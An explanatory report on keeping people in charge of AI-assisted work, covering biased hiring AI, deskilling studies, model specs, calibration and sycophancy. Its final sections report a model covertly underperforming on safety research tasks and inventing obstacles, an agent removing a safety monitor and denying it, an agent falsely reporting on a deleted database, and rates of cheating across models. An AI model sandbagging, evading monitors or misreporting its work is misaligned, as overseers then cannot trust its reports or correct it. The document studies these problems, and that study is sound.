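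Vague goals are normal at work. A manager might tell hiring software to find people who will stay for at least three years. If the software marks down applicants with career gaps, it may be excluding parents and people who have been ill. An engineer might tell an agent to recover as many failed payments as possible, and the agent might retry a card every hour while the customer's bank charges a fee each time. Unlike the people in the die game, the manager and the engineer may not have wanted these results. They made an ethical choice only in the sense that they failed to rule them out.

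An explicit rule makes the choice visible. If the engineer has to write "retry at most three times, and never within a day of a refusal for lack of funds", they have to decide how to treat a customer who can't pay, and a colleague can object to the number. No list of rules covers everything, so the engineer will still need to state a goal. Before the agent acts on that goal, they could at least ask it to list what it intends to do and who would be worse off.

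### Screening applicants with a biased AI

People also adopt an AI's ethical choices when they have nothing to gain from them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or biased for or against White candidates.

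HR Dive reports that people who worked alone or with the neutral AI chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. People with a moderately biased AI matched its bias, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations, and they favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. The bias must have come mainly from the recommendations, since people showed no overall preference without a biased AI.

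Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in a press release that people went along with the AI unless its bias was obvious. The results suggest a bigger problem, because people resisted only a little even when the bias was severe. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening helped somewhat, raising the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's racial stereotype by 13%. The applicants were invented and no real jobs were at stake. Recruiters who will have to work with the person they choose might look harder, but they might also have less time.

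This experiment resembles Anthropic's trial, with the important difference that individually defensible choices can add up to an unacceptable pattern. Choosing between two equally qualified applicants is a judgment call, and a manager can defend either choice. But choosing the White applicant in 45 of 50 such pairs is discrimination, which employment law prohibits in many places however good each reason sounds. This is another reason not to leave control to individual reviewers. The technician who compares outcomes across many shortlists can spot the pattern without knowing who should have got any particular interview.

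That works because most people agree that equally qualified applicants of different races should have equal chances. When people disagree about values, they can't settle it with aggregate figures. If the software favours applicants with steady careers over those with varied ones, a technician can measure exactly how much and still not know whether to correct it. Somebody with the authority to say what the employer wants has to decide.

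### Software that already manages people

The issue extends beyond recruitment. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey of employers for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about software that automates or supports managers' tasks. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, says in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, that more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States took part.

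New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90% of American companies and 79% of European ones use such tools. But the definition includes software that only assigns shifts or tracks tasks, much of which involves no AI in the current sense. The use of tools that evaluate workers' performance is a better measure of how often software helps judge people. OECD figures put their adoption at 27% in Italy, 40% in France and only 11% in Japan, and they are highly prevalent only in the United States.

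Managers mostly thought that the tools improved their decisions. They also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that the tools' logic wasn't easy to follow, and that the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. But a manager who can't follow how a tool reached a rating isn't in a good position to know that the rating improved the decision. More than half of the analysts in Anthropic's trial also thought of their recommendation as mainly their own. The survey measures managers' beliefs, which help predict whether they will keep buying the tools, but it doesn't measure the quality of their decisions.

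The most important judgment in a performance rating is what counts as good work, and it usually comes before any manager looks at a score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems exercise authority by defining what a decision is about, as when merit becomes a score. If the payments company rates its engineers by merged pull requests, an engineer who spends a week preventing one double charge will look less productive than a colleague who merges a series of renamed variables. The engineer's manager can adjust the rating by a few points and feel in control of it, but the choice to count merges has already largely determined the rating, and that choice may have been a default setting.

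Ji also objects that discussions of oversight focus on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person it is used to judge. The engineer knows what the count leaves out and has a strong reason to say so. Asking the people being rated what a score misses would therefore be an easy way to reveal the hidden choice, though they also have a stake in the answer.

### Persuasion or deferral

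At least two explanations fit the 86% in Anthropic's trial. The participants may have been *persuaded*, meaning they weighed the agent's reasons and found them good, or they may have *deferred*, accepting the option because the agent proposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which it was.

People can still be exercising judgment when they choose whichever option an agent argues for, even if a coin toss decided which one that was. Both options were defensible, and the agent made the best honest case for one of them. A thoughtful person who hears only a good argument for yield per hectare may choose it, and the same person might have chosen the other measure after hearing only a good argument for that.

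Some of the evidence does point to deferral. In the 39% of decisions where people took no position and asked nothing, they may not have noticed there was a decision to make. Ji, borrowing from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, says people drift when inertia or procedure leads them into a future they never faced as a choice. Ji is writing about careers and lives, but an analyst can drift into a weighting scheme too. The repeated arguments, however, fit both explanations equally well, because a person can repeat an argument that convinced them or use one to justify a choice they never examined.

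A few additions to the trial would help to separate the two.

| Test | If the person was persuaded | If the person deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gives a weak reason, or none | They follow it less often | They follow it about as often |
| Someone reveals that a coin chose the agent's side | They keep their choice, since the argument is unchanged | They reconsider, since their reason has gone |
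| Someone else makes the best case for the other option | They can say which facts would decide between the two | They ask the agent what to do |
| They do a similar task a month later without the agent | They apply the same reasoning | They return to their old habits |

The first test gives the clearest evidence because researchers can randomize it and don't have to rely on what people say about themselves. The second is the cheapest to run, but embarrassment might make people defend a choice they would otherwise drop.

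Some participants may also have been indifferent. An analyst who thinks both methods are fine has no reason to resist a suggestion, and accepting it shouldn't count as a loss of control. Researchers could detect indifference by making the agent's option take slightly more work, such as an extra ten minutes. Participants who don't care which method they use will switch to the other one.

What would help depends on whether people were persuaded by the agent or deferred to it. People persuaded by a one-sided case need to hear the other side, which an agent could supply. People who defer may listen to both sides and then ask the agent which it recommends, so they need more time, more knowledge of the subject or a stronger reason to care about the result. KIberblick suggests writing down one's own preference before consulting the agent. That might not protect either group, given how often participants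 abandoned positions they had already taken, but it would at least leave a record that the agent had changed their mind.

A company could run a simple version of Anthropic's trial on itself. Suppose 20 engineers each make four design decisions, 80 in total, between two options that senior colleagues agree are sound. For each decision, a coin flip determines which option the engineer's agent favours. If the agent had no influence, an apparent effect of more than about 22 percentage points would be rare, so the company would easily detect one as large as Anthropic's. The company should tell the engineers beforehand that it runs such tests, but not when, and share the results afterwards. Engineers who chose the agent's favoured option all four times can then reconsider those decisions.

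## Do people keep the skill to judge and take over?

An engineer has to know enough to weigh the alternative before reconsidering a design decision. But people who use AI every day get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose their skills this way, and Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who oversee AI agents. Others reply that better tools have always made some skills unnecessary, and that people learn more useful ones instead.

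Engineers at Anthropic disagree about how serious it is to lose coding skills through using AI. Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One engineer worried less about losing those skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Another was sure of losing them but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to".

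Some engineers compared AI to high-level programming languages, which spared programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most programmers no longer understand memory in depth, and most don't need to. The comparison works best for tasks that nobody has to check any more, because programmers seldom have to check the machine code a compiler produces but do have to check what an agent writes.

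Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a previously acquired skill through disuse. An employer can detect this decay by comparing a person's test results with earlier ones. A junior engineer who has always worked with agents has no earlier results, so the missing skill may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

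### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

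The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This is a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, although adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate. The doctors also did many more examinations in the second period (1,382), and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the result. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and those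 patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The researchers also didn't know how long the doctors had spent looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two related measures did not fall significantly, but this objection is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result, though with more statistical uncertainty. Advanced adenomas were so rare, at about six per hundred examinations, that the study could easily have missed a drop of that size.

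The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the AI, still a smaller share than before it was introduced. Perhaps their skills had declined and the AI made up for half of the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and his co-authors later described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive answer.

A longer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

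| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. The trial was large enough to make a lasting loss of skill as large as the one in Poland unlikely for the experienced doctors. But they had done no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden a loss.

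Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish doctors may be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days. But even a temporary loss is a problem for someone who has to take over suddenly. An engineer whose agent fails at three in the morning was relying on it the day before, like the Polish doctors, and has no time to get back into practice.

The Polish results may also reflect a change in what doctors pay attention to. In a letter to the journal under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this *skill reallocation*. A doctor whose AI reliably points out polyps might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That condition is sensible, but the Polish study didn't measure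 whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

### Programmers learning something new

The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomized who uses AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

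Programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users weren't significantly faster, though all 26 finished both tasks and four of the others did not. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped the group without AI understand the library.

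They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and found six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
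| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The trial doesn't show that a programmer who delegates everything would learn as much as they did by asking for explanations.

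The session took about an hour, and the quiz came right after. Someone who used Trio every day might catch up within a month. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because agents require even less from the user. That seems plausible, although an engineer may not need to learn every library an agent uses.

A larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, had a similar result. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some students an unrestricted chatbot for maths practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in an exam taken without the chatbot. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not harm exam results. Tsipursky also mentions a field study suggesting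 that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse and gave up more readily after 10 to 15 minutes with AI. Nobody loses an established skill that quickly, so the drop must come from reduced effort or from missing the practice that other participants got. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), most evidence on AI and skill covers only minutes to weeks, which is too short to show much about the effects of years of use.

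### What people report about themselves

In a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, 319 knowledge workers described 936 work tasks. People with more confidence in AI reported engaging less critically with its output (Dunham, 2026, *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*). They may have checked less because the tool was reliable for those tasks, or people who dislike checking may trust AI more readily, so the finding doesn't show that AI had weakened their thinking. The survey also didn't test what they could do without AI.

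*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times, as the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. The paper interprets changes in their confidence at solving and checking problems as erosion of skill. But confidence is a poor substitute for a test of skill, since the physicians in the heart-sound study became less confident in their own first answers while remaining just as accurate.

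Anthropic's staff survey has the same weakness. The respondents volunteered, their answers weren't anonymous, and they work for the company that sells Claude. An engineer can notice that they write less code by hand, but can't easily notice that they missed a bug they would have caught two years ago. The survey is better evidence of how work has changed than of whether people have kept their skills. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, but that was with the models available in August 2025.

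### Managers' judgment

*AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the main new work on managers, a theoretical model in the *Academy of Management Review*. Dirk Lindebaum and his co-authors argue that managers develop practical wisdom by dealing with people and problems directly. A manager in a hurry may ask a chatbot about a conflict instead of talking to the people involved, and so miss experience that would have improved their judgment. The researchers call the result "epistemic de-skilling", according to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026).

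Lindebaum told Dunham that accountability can have the opposite effect, because managers who must answer for a decision have a reason to think it through. Many managers face both pressures at once. The hiring manager has ten minutes for a shortlist and may still have to defend it to a rejected applicant. The theory doesn't predict which pressure would have the stronger effect.

Researchers could test part of this theory by asking managers to make predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a new employee will stay for a year. If managers who routinely consult AI become worse at such predictions without it, the theory would gain some support. This test can't show whether a judgment call was right, but it would measure one of the abilities that such calls require.

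### What an overseer still needs to know

An overseer doesn't need to be as good at a task as the AI. Shen and Tamkin think overseeing AI-written code depends more on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts than on remembering how to write each line. The study of hidden bugs supports this, since programmers who thought of the right test usually found evidence of the fault. An engineer who knows that refunds and late payments cause trouble can test those cases even if the agent writes better code.

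Engineers have so far learned much of their debugging skill by writing code and getting it wrong. If people learn from these errors, as Shen and Tamkin suggest, a company can't stop them from writing code and assume that they will still learn to debug it. Perhaps people could learn by diagnosing faults in AI-written code instead, but nobody in the trial tried that.

Taking over requires other skills. When the agent breaks the retry service, the engineer needs to know how to switch it off, which customers it has charged and how to restore the last working version. They don't have to write a better service that night. If nobody can do the AI's job by hand at the necessary speed, the company needs a simpler way to keep going, such as suspending retries until morning, and staff can rehearse it.

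The manager could take over by reading all 200 applications, but not 20,000. To judge the software's ranking, the manager has to know the job well enough to recognise a good applicant ranked near the bottom. Managers who have only seen the top ten may not learn what the software tends to miss.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance both with and without AI. This matters because a team's results with AI can improve every year while its members become less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

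### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. Some Anthropic engineers already solve an occasional problem by hand to keep their skills, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) tested the idea in a computer simulation, where workers who did a fifth of their tasks without AI kept 92% more capability than those with no required practice. That figure depends on the simulation's assumed rates of learning and forgetting, so employers can't use it to work out how much practice real people need.

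The Polish clinics were an unplanned test, and the result is less encouraging. After the clinics introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of examinations without it, far more unaided work than most proposals require. If the AI caused the decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors seldom find out when they miss an adenoma. An engineer who fixes every tenth bug by hand gets better feedback, because a bad fix may fail a test.

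Asking for explanations along with answers has stronger evidence behind it, though mostly from studies of students. The guided maths tutor prevented the harm that the unrestricted chatbot caused, but similar restrictions have not yet produced better results than learning without AI, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). That paper tested feedback that makes people notice how much thinking they hand over to AI. People who received it handed over less, but the results suggest that using AI less isn't enough by itself to improve their later work without it.

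Employers probably can't rely on willpower to keep workers skilled. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Workers with an agent that is always available give up very little to get help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes an aviation regulator that encouraged manual practice but didn't measure it, and contrasts this with rules for nuclear reactors, which require both practice and periodic tests. A company that required both would at least find out from the tests if the practice wasn't working.

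Training posts for juniors are the least tested remedy. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose sessions without AI for trainee doctors and formal tests of competence. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI and had no measurable loss of skill afterwards, but each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. This fits the idea of learning the basics by hand before using AI, although the trial didn't compare that approach with using AI from the first day.

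Companies also risk paying for a junior's slow first year and then losing them to a competitor that paid nothing for their training. As a result, too few companies may be willing to train juniors into the experienced reviewers they all need.

### A study that could settle the dispute

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes giving an AI checking tool to teams in a random order. Researchers would measure people's expertise beforehand, then track how much they practise and rely on the tool. They would also assign extra training at random to see whether it makes up for the lost practice. The random order would let them separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same months, which the Polish study could not do. If people practised less but still performed as well without the tool, the fear of deskilling would be exaggerated, at least for that task.

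But every team eventually gets the tool, so the comparison with non-users ends just as long-term effects might begin to appear. Few engineering teams are still new to AI, and METR has found that developers resist working without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which the same doctors alternate between periods with and without AI. These trials work poorly if skills fade or recover slowly, because the effects of one period carry over into the next.

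It may be easier to let everyone keep their AI and randomly choose who practices without it. A company could ask a random half of its engineers to fix every tenth bug by hand for two years, and randomly choose which recruits spend their first six months without agents. Every six months, all of them would work without AI to find planted bugs in AI-written code and take over a failing service in a rehearsal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of bugs caught, the company would need about 390 planted bugs per group, or at least ten for each of 39 engineers.

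If engineers without the extra practice wrote worse code but caught as many bugs, that would be evidence that they had lost a skill they no longer needed. If they caught fewer, the company could compare the cost of practice with the damage the missed bugs would do. If they caught as many but failed the rehearsal, the company should stop counting on them to take over and build a simpler fallback.

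## Can the AI's own conduct leave decisions with people?

Practice without AI, rehearsals and protected review time all require effort from workers or their employers. Developers could also change how the AI behaves. If an agent lists what it didn't test and stops before deleting anything, its user has less to discover alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. It is less clear whether the models behave that way, and whether it helps when they do.

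### What developers want from their models

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic announced the document in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) and uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

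OpenAI gives each rule a level that determines who can change it. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, while a user-level rule applies until the user explicitly sets it aside. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision may have widened it.

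On four points that matter at work, the companies ask for the following.

| | Anthropic wants Claude to | OpenAI wants GPT to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying within the task | Point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them | Get explicit permission for side effects much larger than the request implies |
| Irreversible steps | Take special care before destructive actions, and never cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request | Apply the same permission rule, and pause or stop when told to |
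| Disagreement | Voice its concerns, then try to do the work the user's way | Raise what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Let users who want to learn a skill choose between handing over the work and doing it together |

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the August one. It reports that OpenAI moved the permission rule on side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice, since users could already authorise side effects. The move still matters to an employer because an engineer in a hurry may be able to tell the agent to stop asking, much as many Claude Code users have switched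 off permission prompts. A company that wants the agent to ask before it touches live payment data should therefore enforce this in the software.

Anthropic also considers asking too often a fault. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the things that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". That is sensible, given what happens to people who approve hundreds of requests, but it leaves the agent to judge which steps to ask about.

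The companies want nearly the same thing when a user disagrees with the model. If the engineer insists on hourly retries, either model should mention the bank fees and then write the code. OpenAI says more about what a person might think later. In one of its examples, a user who once asked for help resisting the impulse to have sweets now wants to order a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because ordering the cake without comment or refusing to order it would break the rule. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's reason is that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want.

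The companies differ most over dependence. Anthropic has Claude infer whether a user would endorse relying on it, and treats a stated wish to improve as a sign that they might not. OpenAI has GPT briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose, without lecturing. OpenAI's approach leaves more of the decision with the user, but it works only if they have said they want to learn. A junior engineer with a deadline may never say so, and a manager who cares about the junior's training isn't in the conversation.

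Neither document is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents and lists eight open problems. An employer can still use the two documents as a standard for judging an agent's behavior. If an agent fixes six things nobody asked it to fix, the engineer can report a fault instead of wondering whether the vendor intended it.

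### Confidence that matches accuracy

Staying within the task keeps an agent from taking decisions away from people. To decide well, people also need to know which of its outputs to doubt. OpenAI's (2025) version of the Spec already listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

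A model's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If an agent makes 100 code changes, 90 of them right, and gives each one 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer can't tell which changes to check. If it instead gives eighty of them 98% confidence and the other twenty 58%, and both figures are accurate, the engineer can review only those twenty, which should contain about eight of the ten faulty changes.

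In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements change what people believe. Participants read a model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

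That second improvement matters more, because the main problem in earlier experiments was that people followed the AI in the wrong cases. But estimating the accuracy of a trivia answer takes little effort, while an engineer who reads "58% confident" at five o'clock has to stay late to act on it. The method also depends on the model having some internal signal that it may be wrong, which it won't have if it has misunderstood what the engineer wanted.

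### What the agent did not check

A list of unchecked items may be more useful to a reviewer than a confidence percentage. The engineer knows what to do next after reading "I did not test payments that succeed after the timeout", but not after reading "85% confident". The equivalent for the manager is "licence number present, not verified with the issuer".

Few trials have directly tested such lists of unchecked items. The closest evidence is about sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give a reader something to test the answer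 against, as a list of unchecked items would. Unlike a source, though, the list is itself one of the agent's claims, and it looks complete even if the agent has left an item off.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

An agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. This has worked poorly as a safeguard against error, since the physicians in the heart-sound study gave up correct first answers when the AI contradicted them. It may be more useful for judgment calls, because the person at least notices that there is a choice to make.

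The order creates a new problem if the agent can see the engineer's answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants shifted their answers towards beliefs the user had mentioned. An engineer who writes "I'd retry after an hour" may get back a well-argued case for an hour and mistake it for an independent opinion. The tool could avoid this by hiding the engineer's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

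The remaining behaviour is to give the best case for each option. This addresses the problem seen in the coin-flip trial, where people mostly followed an agent that argued for one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged contested factual claims, such as claims about Covid-19, more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

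The experiment shows that debate helps people find the truth about factual claims, which can be checked against known answers, but it can't show that two-sided advice makes a judgment call more truly the person's own. A suitable trial would keep the coin flip but have half of the agents argue for both options before stating which they prefer. If people followed the coin just as often with those agents, hearing a good argument for each option would have done nothing to protect their judgment. An agent can also favour one side while appearing to present both, for example by giving a concrete example only for the option it prefers and discussing that option last.

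### Why users reward agreement

These behaviours compete with *sycophancy*, which users like more. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing when it shouldn't. Under the October Spec, users can ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but GPT should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

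*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A manager who describes a dispute with an employee to such a model could become more certain of their opinion without learning anything new about the dispute.

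Ratings like these can feed back into training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is close to the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, although the ratings came from ordinary chats and not from tired engineers reviewing an agent's plans.

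Users' approval was also misleading in a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common in personal matters such as relationships than in technical work. In typical examples, Claude passed moral judgment on someone who wasn't there, or wrote an entire emotionally charged message that the user apparently sent unchanged.

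Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on a judgment or script taken from the AI, and some of these users expressed regret. Users who had apparently acted on a false belief still gave good ratings. So people can recognise some mistakes in hindsight, but not while they still hold the false belief behind them.

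One severe case in a thousand conversations is rare for a single user, but a company whose managers have 5,000 conversations a week with an AI could see up to five a week if those conversations resemble the study's sample. They may not, because most office work is less personal. But managers do ask for help with warnings, dismissals and quarrels between colleagues, where the absent person's job is at stake. The study also relied on Claude to classify the conversations, and it mostly measured potential for harm rather than actual harm.

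Developers can reduce flattery. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to free and low-cost plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site. This is hard for outsiders to verify, because users who like being agreed with will report that they benefited. An employer can judge a tool better than a consumer can, by looking at how often the resulting decisions later needed correcting rather than how much staff enjoy using it.

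### Agents that misreport their work

A reviewer can see flattery in the text, but it is harder to spot an agent that does less than it could and presents the result as its best. Anthropic expressly rules this out. If Claude decides not to help fully, Askell and Carlsmith want it to be a "transparent conscientious objector" that says so, even if it keeps its reasons private.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its own models, GPT-6 Astra, had failed to meet this standard. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks in two versions, one serving safety research and the other serving research into making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in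 the other, and it did not disclose that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI mainly objects to the concealment, because it thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company did not find the exact cause. Its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

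A human reviewer would probably have missed it as well. Even on the capability tasks, the model left 84% of the items unfinished, so an unfinished item was not unusual. An engineer who sees one failed attempt and a plausible explanation will reasonably conclude that the problem was hard. Only a comparison across many tasks could reveal the pattern. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, a team would need about 490 graded items of each kind and a reason to compare them.

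The tasks concerned AI safety research, and nobody has shown that the same model does worse work on payment code. The finding matters for ordinary work because it undermines an inference reviewers routinely make, that if an agent tried a task and failed, the task is hard.

Constantin mentions another case from October 2026, in which OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial resembles the Replit agent's false report about the deleted database.

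How often agents cheat varies greatly between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the company's own tests of agents in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
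| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

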